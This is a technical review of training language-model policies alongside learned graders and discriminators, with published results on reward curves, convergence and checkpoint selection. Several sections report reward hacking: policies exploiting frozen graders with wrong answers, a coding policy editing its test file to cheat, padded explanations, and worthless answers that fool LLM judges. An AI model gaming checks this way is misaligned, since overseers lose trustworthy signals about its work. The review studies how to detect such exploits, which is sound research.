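Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what the best possible discriminator would output in this game. Let τ(y) be the teacher's probability of giving response y to some prompt, and let q(y) be the probability of y among the student responses used to train the discriminator. The best score is

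r(y) = ln[τ(y)/q(y)] + c

where c is the same for all responses to that prompt.

To see why, take two responses, i and j, and let d be the score of i minus the score of j. The teacher gives i and the student j with probability τ_i q_j, and the reverse happens with probability τ_j q_i. The two cases contribute

τ_i q_j ln(1 + e^−d) + τ_j q_i ln(1 + e^d)

to the average loss. This is smallest when e^d = τ_i q_j / (τ_j q_i), so d is the difference between ln(τ/q) for i and ln(τ/q) for j. Only differences between scores matter, which is why c can be anything. The proof assumes that both models give every response some probability and that the discriminator can represent any scoring function.

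The formula contains the student's probabilities, so the reward for a response changes when the student changes, even if the response and the teacher stay the same. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The best discriminator then scores A above B by ln 4 − ln ¼ = 2.77.

They propose training the discriminator partly on the student's older responses. If half of its student examples come from a time when the student gave A and B equally often, A makes up 35% of all the student examples and the gap falls to 2.01. The table continues the example as the student learns. The last column, the teacher's average score minus the student's, is useful because c cancels out.

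| Student's answers (A, B) | Older responses in the discriminator's training | Score of A minus score of B | Teacher's average score minus student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 80% | None | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| 20%, 80% | Half, split evenly between A and B | 2.01 | 1.20 |
| 50%, 50% | None | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| 80%, 20% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | None | −0.81 | 0.08 |

Answer A earns a large bonus at first, no bonus when the student gives it as often as the teacher does, and a penalty when the student gives it more often than that. This kind of reward measures how underused an answer is, not how good it is.

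Mixing in older responses makes the reward less sensitive to the student's latest change, but also biases it. If the student already matched the teacher but half of its examples were older ones, split evenly between A and B, the best discriminator would still score A 0.77 higher than B and push the student past the teacher. Ma and colleagues' theory guarantees a more accurate reward only if this bias is smaller than the reduction in random error. Their pool holds responses from only about 16 steps, so the older ones should be fairly similar to the new ones.

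With only two kinds of answer, the change from 2.77 to 2.01 would make no difference under GRPO. If a group of eight contains two As and six Bs, each A gets an advantage of 1.73 and each B gets −0.58, however large the gap between their scores. As Ma and colleagues point out, mixing in older responses affects the policy's update only if it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which it can do when there are more than two kinds of answer.

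### Learning from right and wrong answers

In label-trained grading, the grader learns from examples marked correct or incorrect. Such graders are also common outside co-training. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a family of graders trained as classifiers, and lists one system, RL-Tango, that trains a policy and a grader together.

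*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a grader for mathematics on about 58,700 solutions to which a rule-based checker and a language model had both given the same label. If the grader gives a solution a probability s of being correct, its loss is −ln s when the solution is correct and −ln(1 − s) when it isn't.

Training a policy against a learning grader is not a zero-sum game. If the policy answers everything correctly and the grader recognises every answer as correct, the policy has the highest possible reward and the grader has the lowest possible loss. In a GAN, a perfect generator reduces the discriminator to guessing. *RLAnything* (2026) makes the overlap between the policy's and grader's objectives explicit by rewarding the grader when its judgement of a step agrees with a signal based partly on the final outcome. The objectives still conflict over wrong answers that look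 right, because a high score for such an answer raises both the policy's reward and the grader's loss.

A label-trained grader's loss can also fall without the grader becoming more skilful. Consider a grader that ignores the solution and always outputs the policy's current accuracy, a. Its average loss is

−a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

| Policy's accuracy | Loss of a grader that only states this accuracy (nats) |
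|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.325 |
| 95% | 0.199 |

A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. The loss falls by 71% between the first row and the last, but the grader cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones in any row. A grader that always gave the true label a probability of 0.8 would be far more useful, yet its loss would be 0.223 whatever the policy's accuracy, which is higher than the 0.199 in the last row.

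The grader in the table is artificial. It gives every response in a group the same score, so all the advantages are zero and GRPO gives the policy no training signal. A policy that improved must have had a better grader or another source of reward. But a real grader's loss also depends on the policy's accuracy, as well as on what the grader has learned. The loss can even rise without the grader getting worse, since a switch to harder problems would bring the policy's accuracy back towards 50%.

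Cooper avoids this problem during co-training by switching to a pairwise loss. For each problem, it takes one of the policy's responses that the rule-based checker accepts, uses another language model to turn it into a wrong solution, and trains the grader to score the original higher. Every pair has one right and one wrong solution, so the policy's accuracy no longer determines the proportion of each. However, the wrong solutions are deliberate corruptions rather than the policy's own mistakes, so the grader's loss could be low even if the grader misjudged the errors the policy makes.

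### Mixed schemes

A fixed verifier, such as a set of unit tests for a program, can check whether an answer is correct but not whether it is readable. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a verifier with a discriminator that learns to recognise human work. The reward is zero if the verifier rejects the response, and otherwise it is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the response. A response that passes the tests but rewrites the whole program gets a low reward if human programmers usually make small edits.

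Only the discriminator's part of the reward function changes during training. The average reward is the share of responses that pass the verifier times the discriminator's average probability on those responses. An average reward of 0.2 could therefore come from a policy that passes 40% of the time with an average probability of 0.5, or from one that passes 80% of the time with an average probability of 0.25. The pass rate is comparable across training steps, so logging the two factors separately makes the reward curve much easier to interpret.

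If the discriminator is optimal, the probability it contributes as a factor in the reward averages at most 0.5 on the policy's passing responses, and it reaches 0.5 when those responses match human ones. A policy that passes every test and is indistinguishable from a human therefore has an average reward of 0.5. A higher average would mean that the discriminator lags behind the policy or is miscalibrated, much as a GAN discriminator loss above ln 2 would.

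The match covers only the features the discriminator sees. Damani and colleagues give it selected features, such as the fixed program without the model's reasoning, so that it doesn't rely on irrelevant differences. A discriminator at chance would therefore not show whether the omitted features match.

Some systems don't fit neatly into either group. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a discriminator trained to tell expert reasoning from the policy's learns to judge style. They count the policy's reasoning as a good example if it reaches the expert's answer and as a bad example otherwise, and they add corrupted expert reasoning to the bad examples. As the policy improves, more of the good examples come from the policy and fewer of the bad ones do, so the grader's task keeps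 changing even though its labels depend on answers.

### Why average reward is hard to compare across steps

A rising average reward from a frozen grader at least means that the policy has become better at getting high scores from that grader. When the grader is also learning, a change in the average reward may come from either network, as with a GAN's loss. In adversarial imitation, each grader update tends to lower the scores of the policy's current outputs relative to the teacher's. The average reward could therefore stay flat or fall while the policy gets closer to the teacher.

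The level of the reward may not mean anything, because a grader trained only on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores without changing its loss. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes the scale of such a grader's rewards as arbitrary too, and normalises them every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) also normalises its rewards, as does *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) in an adversarial setting, where the current rewards may be very different from those that earlier versions of the grader gave.

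Even without co-training, scores from different graders can't be compared directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots policies' ratings by four graders and warns against comparing heights across the plots, because each grader's ratings were fitted separately. It compares the policies using one outside evaluator instead. A co-trained grader changes slightly with every update, so a single reward curve combines scores from what are in effect different graders.

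GRPO keeps these shifts from affecting the policy, but it also hides them. If an update to the grader raised all its scores by 3, the logged reward would jump while the policy's training continued unchanged. The advantages don't show whether the policy is improving either, because they average zero in every group, and eight excellent responses can produce the same advantages as eight terrible ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an advantage measures only how a response compares with others to the same prompt.

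Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some groups of responses more weight than others, and it had to use one scale for the whole batch because a separate scale for each group would have cancelled the extra weight.

As a result, near an equilibrium, a grader that gives almost equal scores can still push a GRPO policy at full strength, even if the remaining differences are noise. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In a GAN, by contrast, a discriminator that becomes flat stops pushing the generator. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses twice with the same grader and found that the two sets of scores could produce policy updates pointing in partly opposite directions. A policy may therefore keep changing after the grader's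 scores have stopped providing a useful training signal.

The teacher's average score minus the student's, as in the earlier table, is more useful to track than the reward alone. With an optimal discriminator, this difference equals KL(τ‖π) + KL(π‖τ), where τ and π are the teacher's and student's distributions, and is zero only when the student matches the teacher. But, as with a GAN's loss, the difference is a reliable measure of that match only if the discriminator is close to optimal for the current student.

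### Where the analogy weakens

GANs usually start from random weights, as Ho and Ermon's networks did, while language models start from extensive pretraining. Chi and colleagues began with a student that could already follow instructions, built the discriminator from the same model, and trained both on the teacher's responses for one epoch before adversarial training. They considered this warm-up crucial, and the student barely improved when they left out the discriminator's warm-up. After a warm-up, a loss near ln 2 is less likely to come from a discriminator that hasn't learned anything yet.

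The proof that a perfect discriminator exists for images relies on the real and generated images lying on thin surfaces that hardly meet. A language model, however, typically gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so the teacher's and student's distributions overlap and the best discriminator's loss isn't automatically zero. The overlap may still be small for long responses. If the teacher's and student's choices differ by a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats per token, 500 tokens add up to 10 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. A discriminator could then be nearly perfect even if the student's writing is very similar to the teacher's.

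The policy also receives a different training signal. A GAN's generator receives the slope of the discriminator's output, which shows how to change each pixel. The policy receives only a score for each response, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no slope to follow. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) draws the same contrast between GANs and adversarial imitation. Arjovsky and Bottou's result about vanishing gradients therefore doesn't apply directly, because a discriminator can be flat around every response and still rank the responses usefully. But the policy can learn only from responses it produces. If it never gives answer A, the discriminator's high score for A has no effect, so a policy may find it harder than a GAN's generator to recover an answer it has stopped giving.

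Most of these systems also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two, with β = 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in Chi and colleagues' work. It can move the point at which training settles. If the discriminator is always optimal and the rewards aren't normalised, the policy settles where its probabilities are proportional to

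τ^(1/(1+β)) × ref^(β/(1+β))

where ref is the reference model's probability. In the example with A and B, suppose the reference model gives A 20% of the time. With β = 1, the policy would stop at 50% instead of the teacher's 80%, and the discriminator would still be able to tell them apart. With β = 0.04 it would reach 78%, and with β = 0.001 almost exactly 80%. A strong penalty could therefore make the curves settle early, but penalties of the usual size probably don't do much in this simple case.

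*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the penalty. Cooper's algorithm replaces the reference model with the current policy at every iteration, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in one iteration but not how far it drifts over the whole run.

The largest difference is that reinforcement learning often has no sample of ideal outputs. A GAN has real photographs, which the JSD, FID and coverage compare with the generated images, whereas a label-trained grader has only marks for right and wrong. A policy that solves every problem by the same method gets full marks, and the labels don't show whether it has lost other good methods. Adversarial imitation does have reference outputs, but there may be few for each prompt. Ma and colleagues had 192,014 teacher responses, but compared each student response with a single teacher response to the same prompt. One response can't show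 how varied the teacher's answers to that prompt would have been, so the discriminator has to learn this from other prompts.

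## What did grader and reward curves show in published co-training runs?

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed record of co-training from a simulator of stock-market trading. It tracks a critic throughout training and separately measures how realistic the simulated trading was.

A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called the limit order book. Each new order, cancellation or trade is a message that changes the book. The simulator is a network with 78.5 million parameters, already trained to predict the next message in the trading of Google's shares. It is given 500 real messages and generates the next 500, which a matching engine, the program that executes orders on an exchange, carries out. Small errors build up, and before co-training the simulator's divergence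 from real trading was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25.

The critic consisted of five networks trained from scratch to tell real continuations from simulated ones, using the Wasserstein loss and an R1 penalty. No gradient can pass through the matching engine, so the researchers trained the simulator with an evolution strategy. At each step they tried 16 slightly altered copies of the simulator on the same 128 stretches of trading, then moved its weights towards the copies that scored best. The score was the average of the five networks' outputs minus their standard deviation, so disagreement between the networks lowered it. They also penalised the simulator for drifting from its pre-trained version.

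The outside measure was LOB-Bench, a fixed set of market statistics such as traded prices, volumes and the time between messages. For each of 21 statistics, the researchers computed the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated values, and averaged the distances into a single error.

### Reward rose while realism fell

Bismuth and colleagues first trained three simulators for 50 steps each. They also measured the critic's AUC (area under the curve) on held-out data. Here, AUC is the probability that the critic scores a random real sample above a random simulated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column is the critic's cross-entropy, its average loss when its scores are converted to probabilities. A critic that always answered 1/2 would have a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693.

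| Point in training | Error compared with the pre-trained simulator | Critic's AUC | Critic's cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | About the same | 0.62 | Above 0.693 |
| Steps 15–20 | 16% to 22% lower | Falling | Above 0.693 |
| Steps 20–25 | Starting to rise | 0.51 | About 0.80, its peak |
| Later, up to step 50 | About the same in two runs, 25% higher in the third | 0.64 | Below 0.693 |

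The reward kept rising after realism had peaked because the simulator was learning to exploit the critic. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have given a simulator no better than the one before co-training, and in one run a much worse one.

The simulator's scores could rise even as the critic got better at recognising its output, because a Wasserstein critic's scores have no fixed level. Suppose real trading scores 1.0 on average and simulated trading 0.5, and later they score 3.0 and 1.5. The reward has tripled, but so has the gap between the real and simulated scores.

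Unlike the reward, AUC can be compared between versions of the critic, because it depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't change if the critic adds a constant to all of them or stretches their scale. In these runs, AUC on held-out data fell while realism improved and rose again when realism got worse, a reversal that the reward didn't show.

Choosing a checkpoint by AUC would still have picked one slightly too late, because AUC was lowest at steps 20 to 25, after realism had peaked. A single reading is also ambiguous. An AUC of 0.56 could come from a simulator that is still improving or from one that is already getting worse, so the engineer has to train past the turning point to identify it.

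An AUC near 0.5 also did not mean that the simulator matched the market. In ten later runs, the average AUC had fallen to 0.52 by step 20, but the error of the chosen checkpoints was only 17.6% lower than the pre-trained simulator's. Even a perfect simulator would have some error, because the samples are finite. But one statistic, the spread between the best buying and selling prices, had become 34% less accurate. The critic received only the messages, not the order book, so it could detect this problem only indirectly.

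The cross-entropy was harder to interpret than the AUC. It was above ln 2 during all the useful training, so the critic's probabilities were worse than a constant 1/2, even at the start, when it could rank real trading above simulated trading fairly often. At the peak, the critic was close to guessing but too confident. A critic that is right half the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.72 has a loss of 0.80. The loss fell below ln 2 only after the turn, so an engineer waiting for it to reach that equilibrium value would have kept training until the simulator was getting worse.

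Two other common curves didn't show the turn either. In the ten later runs, the simulator's error at predicting the next real message had risen 0.1% by step 20 and stayed there until step 30. Its KL divergence from the pre-trained version rose steadily from step 10 to step 30.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the critic

Bismuth and colleagues therefore ignored the critic when choosing which copies to keep. They stopped the ten later runs at step 30, computed the LOB-Bench error of every second copy and kept the best, which came from between steps 10 and 20. They then tested each chosen copy once, on previously unused trading data from January and February 2026. The 17.6% improvement comes from this test.

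Picking the best of many copies can make random variation look like progress. To check for this, the researchers made eight copies of the pre-trained simulator with random changes of similar size, then selected the best one in the same way. The selected copy's error was 5.3% higher than the original's. Continuing the ordinary pre-training with the same amount of computation made no clear difference. The gain therefore seems to come from training against the critic.

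The selection and the final test used the same statistics, so agreement between them is not fully independent evidence. A separate measure of how errors build up along a continuation also improved, with divergence from real trading growing 2.3-fold over 500 messages instead of 3.1-fold.

The evolution strategy and GRPO differed more on this second measure than on the first. When the researchers replaced the evolution strategy with GRPO, the LOB-Bench error fell by 16.0%, almost as much as before. But the GRPO simulators diverged from real trading much more in the first 25 messages. By message 500, their total divergence was only 1.0% below the pre-trained simulator's, compared with 11.3% for the evolution strategy.

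The best stopping point also depended on the settings. The best checkpoint typically came at step 20 with 16 altered copies per step, but at step 15 with 32 or 64 copies, even though the total number of simulated continuations was the same. More copies gave a more precise estimate of how to raise the score, but the critic got no extra updates to compensate. A stopping step from one run therefore can't safely be reused in a run with different settings.

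### A critic built from the generator's features

How misleading the reward was depended on what the critic saw. In one version, Bismuth and colleagues passed each continuation through a frozen copy of the simulator and gave the critic the resulting internal features. This saves computation, but the simulator could easily exploit it. Reward and LOB-Bench error had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8, so higher reward generally went with less realistic trading.

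| What the critic saw | Average change in error | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own features | −21.4% | −11.5% to −28.2% |
| Hand-designed market statistics | −8.5% | −2.4% to −11.6% |
| The messages themselves | −17.5% | −15.7% to −19.7% |

These results are for checkpoints chosen by LOB-Bench. Surprisingly, the critic with the misleading reward has the best average, though with only three runs the difference between −21.4% and −17.5% may be chance. That critic evidently gave useful training early on, but two of its three runs later fell back to the pre-trained simulator's level. Because LOB-Bench is an outside measure, the researchers could use it to select checkpoints from before the decline. So a reward can be useful for training for a while and still be a bad way to choose when to stop.

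### A frozen grader and a live one

In the market simulator, reward hacking happened even though the critic kept learning. Hong and colleagues directly compared a live grader with a frozen one when they used Cooper to train small language models on mathematics.

With the frozen grader, the average reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120. At about the same time, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, dropped from 58% to below 52%. It was 29.7% at the final evaluation, compared with 54.6% before training. The policy had learned to write answers that the grader wrongly accepted. With the live grader, the reward stayed around 0.5 while accuracy rose to 58.1%.

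Neither reward curve followed the policy's accuracy. The frozen grader's reward rose to its maximum as the policy failed, while the reward from Cooper's co-trained grader stayed flat around 0.5 as the policy improved. That 0.5 doesn't mean half the answers were correct, because Cooper's pairwise loss doesn't fix the level of the grader's scores. The sudden jump in the frozen grader's reward could have warned of trouble, as could the jump in BigGAN's loss, but in both cases the damage had already begun.

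Hong and colleagues also tested the live grader throughout training on VerifyBench, a fixed set of answers labelled right or wrong. Its accuracy stayed near 89.7%, varying by less than half a percentage point. This is good evidence that the updates didn't spoil the grader, but not that the policy couldn't exploit it, because a fixed benchmark doesn't include the answers a policy has only just learned to write. The frozen grader would have scored 89.4% at every step of the run in which the policy exploited it.

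There is strong evidence that updating the grader works better than freezing it, but much weaker evidence that it works better than using no learned grader. Averaged over five benchmarks, the larger policy reached 58.0% with Cooper and 57.5% with a simple rule-based checker, while the smaller policy reached 42.7% and 42.2%.

### Discriminator accuracy near chance

When the grader is a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's outputs from those of a teacher or an expert, an accuracy near 50% should be a sign that the policy has succeeded. To check this, Fanconi and colleagues plotted the learned reward and the discriminator's accuracy alongside the policy's accuracy on held-out questions. They treated a discriminator accuracy near 50% as meaningful only if the policy was also answering more questions correctly. The reward sometimes rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell, without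 any lasting improvement in the answers.

This was more common when the grader scored every token of the reasoning than when it scored only the last token. The table compares three versions of the grader, used to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AUC is the probability that the grader scores a correct solution above an incorrect one. Calibration error is the typical gap between the grader's probability and the share of solutions that are correct.

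| Tokens scored | Policy's accuracy | Grader's AUC | Grader's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 85.8% | 0.70 | 8.3% |
| Every 15th token | 78.8% | 0.70 | 7.5% |
| Every token | 38.4% | 0.71 | 45.2% |

The last policy did far worse than ordinary training on the expert solutions, which gave 70.1%. The researchers had saved the copy with the best validation accuracy in each run, so a late collapse alone doesn't explain the poor result.

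The grader's AUC didn't reveal this failure. It measures how well the grader separates correct from incorrect solutions, which can stay the same whether the policy gets 38% or 86% of the problems right. The AUC in the market simulator was informative because it measured how well simulated trading could be told apart from real trading, so it responded to changes in the simulator's output.

Calibration error revealed the failure on GSM8K but was less helpful on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The most accurate policy there scored 50.6%, but its grader had a calibration error of 35.6%. The policy whose grader scored only the last token reached 48.5%, and that grader's calibration error was 17.2%.

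The learned reward could still be useful when the policy was bad. Fanconi and colleagues took the policy with 38.4% accuracy, generated 16 solutions to each problem, and chose the one with the highest reward, which raised accuracy to 55.7%. A grader can therefore rank solutions to the same problem well even if its average reward is a poor record of training.

How well the reward tracks correctness also depends on the labels used to train the grader. When the researchers trained a grader for a smaller model only to separate expert solutions from the policy's, the correlation between reward and correctness was just 0.18. It rose to 0.47 when they labelled the policy's solutions by whether they reached the expert's answer, and to 0.54 when they added deliberately corrupted expert solutions. The policy's accuracy rose from 31% to 56% with the first change and stayed at about that level with the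 second. With the original labels, a rising reward would have been weak evidence that the answers were right.

### Dips below chance

A discriminator's accuracy can also fall below 50%. Ma and colleagues re-ran the adversarial distillation method that Ye, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Before each discriminator update, they measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above a fresh response from the student. They then repeated the run with half the discriminator's examples taken from a pool of recent comparisons.

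| Measure over 748 updates | Fresh responses only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Readings below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

A reading below 0.5 means the discriminator scored the student's response above the teacher's in more than half of the pairs, which can happen when the discriminator lags behind the student. Random variation may explain some of the dips. If each reading used 256 pairs, the discriminator's batch size, the standard error near 0.5 would be about 0.03. A reading of 0.461 would then be consistent with guessing, but 0.414 would be harder to explain by chance.

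Ma and colleagues warn against reading too much into the difference. The numbers come from one run of each method, and successive readings within a run aren't independent. Each discriminator was also paired with a different student, so the smoother curve may reflect a steadier student, a steadier discriminator or both.

As an outside measure, three other language models judged the finished students' answers. The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points out of 100, depending on the student and the judge, and scores rose in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. These combinations share prompts, so they aren't 24 independent tests. The judges didn't score the students during training, so their results can't show whether answers got worse during the dips.

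The judges rated the students trained without the pool above the original models, by 0.6 to 4.1 points on average, but the discriminator in the tracked run still recognised the teacher's response about nine times in ten. A student can therefore improve while the discriminator's accuracy is far above chance, just as a GAN's images can improve while its discriminator loss is near zero. Average accuracy was also almost the same with and without the pool, so it was little help in choosing between the two methods.

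Ma and colleagues also gave both final discriminators the same eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.80. The two discriminators mostly agreed on which responses were better, but they would have given a policy somewhat different rewards for the same text.

### Update rules that shape the curve

Some training programs pause the grader's updates when it gets too far ahead of the policy. This can steady training, but it makes the grader's curve less informative, because the curve then partly reflects the pausing rule.

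Damani and colleagues updated their discriminator only when its accuracy on the policy's latest outputs fell below 0.8. Suppose each policy update lowers that accuracy by 0.02 and each discriminator update raises it by 0.05. Accuracy would then stay between 0.78 and 0.84, however much the policy had improved. With a threshold of 0.7, it would stay between 0.68 and 0.74. A flat accuracy curve would therefore mainly reflect the chosen threshold, and would not show that training had stalled or reached an equilibrium.

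The curve would become informative again if accuracy stayed well below 0.8 despite an update at every step. The discriminator would then be unable to recover its earlier accuracy, either because the policy's outputs had become very similar to human ones or because the discriminator was too weak to find the remaining differences.

Outside measures were more useful in these experiments. In one task, the policy had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in a program and return the program with its test file, which it could change to cheat. The training reward used the returned test file, but Damani and colleagues also ran the original, so the gap between the two pass rates showed how often the policy cheated. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. The researchers suspect that once altered test files became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the policy's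 work.

By the end, the policy solved about 60% of the puzzles, up from 20%, and cheated about 1% of the time. Without the discriminator, policies cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The discriminator had an advantage here, since 90% of the example solutions it learned from were honest.

Response length was another useful outside measure. When the discriminator read whole short stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. The verifier's reward was also lower and less stable. Both the length swings and the reward improved when the discriminator instead read summaries of each story's plot, characters and style. Discriminator accuracy held near a threshold could easily have hidden these swings.

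Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, used a similar rule for a policy that plays chords to a live melody. Earlier training had rewarded chords that fitted the melody, and the policy had learned to repeat a few safe ones. The researchers added a discriminator that compared its chord sequences with those in real songs, and a reward of

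−ln(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's probability that the sequence is real. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator at every fifth one. After that, they updated it only when this reward had averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63.

If the reward rises above 1.0, the discriminator learns and tends to push it back down. If the reward is below 1.0, the discriminator stays frozen and the policy can raise it. The rule therefore tends to pull the reward towards 1.0, whatever the quality of the music. It also leaves few points on the discriminator's curve, because the discriminator was updated only 67 times over 1,000 policy updates, and only 27 of those came in the last 800 policy updates.

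Other choices affected the level of the curve. Each logged value was an average over the eight small training steps in an update, so the logged loss was lower and the accuracy higher than before the update began. The researchers also softened the labels to stop the discriminator from becoming too confident. In the usual form of this method, the targets would be 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, and even a perfect discriminator would have a loss of about 0.20.

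The evidence that the music improved came from two other measures. The table shows how often the melody note belonged to the chord being played, and a diversity score that estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords | Melody notes that fit the chord | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without the discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| Policy with the discriminator | 49.7% | 26.6 |
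| Real songs | 72.7% | 27.9 |

The diversity score isn't completely independent of the training, because it uses features from one of the reward models used to train the policy. Wu and colleagues also asked 12 experienced musicians to play with the system. The musicians found that it adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system without a discriminator. But the earlier system had also learned from fewer songs, so the discriminator may not account for the whole difference.

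Training the discriminator alongside the policy didn't prevent every kind of reward hacking. Without the fixed penalties for breaking musical rules, the policy began to produce invalid chord sequences that exploited the remaining rewards. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences made the output usable again.

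## Which measurements would show that policy–grader training has converged?

A grader too weak to notice mistakes can be at equilibrium with a bad policy. A convincing case for convergence therefore needs evidence that new opponents gain little and that the policy's answers are still varied and are good by some independent standard. The GAN measures suggest a procedure for checking each of these. Researchers have tried several of the procedures with fixed graders, but applying them to a grader that learns alongside the policy is mostly extrapolation.

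### A new grader for a frozen policy

An engineer can freeze the policy and train a new grader to find faults in its outputs, much as Arjovsky and Bottou did with frozen generators. In adversarial imitation, the new grader needs only labels showing who wrote each response. The final measurement should use prompts that neither grader has seen.

If the live grader recognises the teacher's response 52% of the time on these prompts and the new grader does so 80% of the time, the policy still differs from the teacher, and the live grader was near chance because it was weak or out of date. If the new grader also stays near chance, there is stronger evidence that the policy matches the teacher, but this doesn't rule out differences that a grader of that size can't detect.

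High grader accuracy is harder to interpret, because a grader can recognize even a very good policy's output if the response is long. It is probably more useful to train a separate grader of the same kind, for the same number of steps, against each of several saved policies and see whether accuracy falls from one policy to the next.

Training a new grader to separate right answers from wrong ones requires new correctness labels, since the old ones cover the mistakes of earlier policies. The engineer can then compare the live and new graders on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same problem, which keeps the policy's overall accuracy from affecting the result. If the new grader ranks the pairs much better, the live one has missed something it could have learned. If they do equally well, they may still miss the same errors, especially if both started from the same pretrained model.

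### A new policy for a frozen grader

The engineer can also freeze the grader and train a new policy against it. Game-playing researchers do this to measure an agent's exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by training to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studies Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. It reports that new agents trained against a frozen copy of Solly earned about 1.0 units per round if that copy had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against later copies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its exploiting agent until it stops improving and reports how often that agent succeeds.

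A game's rules determine who has won, but a higher score from a grader may come from better answers or from an exploit. The engineer therefore also needs correctness labels or some other outside measure of the new policy's answers.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained language models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and a program could work out exactly which of them accounted for the decision. The models trained against flawed graders while this program scored every explanation in the background, which gave the researchers an exact measure independent of the graders.

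One grader checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features can't lower that score, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. On rules the policy had not trained on, the grader's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87, averaged over two runs.

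Another grader used an out-of-date copy of the rules. In two runs, its scores ended at only 0.62 and 0.46, while the policies' true scores rose to 0.88 and 0.84. The grader underestimated quality but still ranked explanations almost correctly, and group-based training relies mostly on ranking. So the engineer should check whether the grader's score and the outside measure move together, rather than how high the grader's score is.

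These graders were fixed from the start. Bismuth and colleagues suggest freezing the critic from their market simulator to study reward hacking separately from co-training, but leave this to future work. An exploit found this way would not prove that co-training had failed, because a grader that was still training might have corrected the error at its next update. The test could instead let the grader make a few updates, borrowing the idea behind the proximal duality gap. An exploit that still worked after those updates would be more worrying.

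### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no exploit is weak evidence if it was too short to find one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give an idea of how long it might need to be. They trained policies on mathematics problems against seven frozen language models acting as judges, with a hidden checker for the correct answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket.

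For each type of worthless answer, the researchers calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewards it earns per training step. They multiplied the 256 responses per step by the share of the policy's responses that are of this type and by the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A type that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while a type that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3.

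Policies learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first learned the type of exploit with the highest exposure. The type that the grader accepted most often came first in only six. Auditing the grader alone is therefore not enough to predict which flaw a policy will find.

Policies hardly ever write such answers unprompted, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the data used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 types studied. At that rate, a 300-step run would produce about eight rewarded answers, even if a judge accepted every one. The exploits that took hold had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand, and reaching 234 would take more than 8,000 steps.

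In one run without planted answers, the policy produced five worthless answers in 76,800 responses and developed no exploit. With planted answers, policies exploited the same judge in all three runs on hard problems. The judge had the same flaw in the run without planted answers, but the policy produced too few of the answers that would have revealed it.

Exploits developed only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only rewarded one in its group and so gets a large advantage. Searching for exploits on easy problems could miss a flaw that matters on hard ones.

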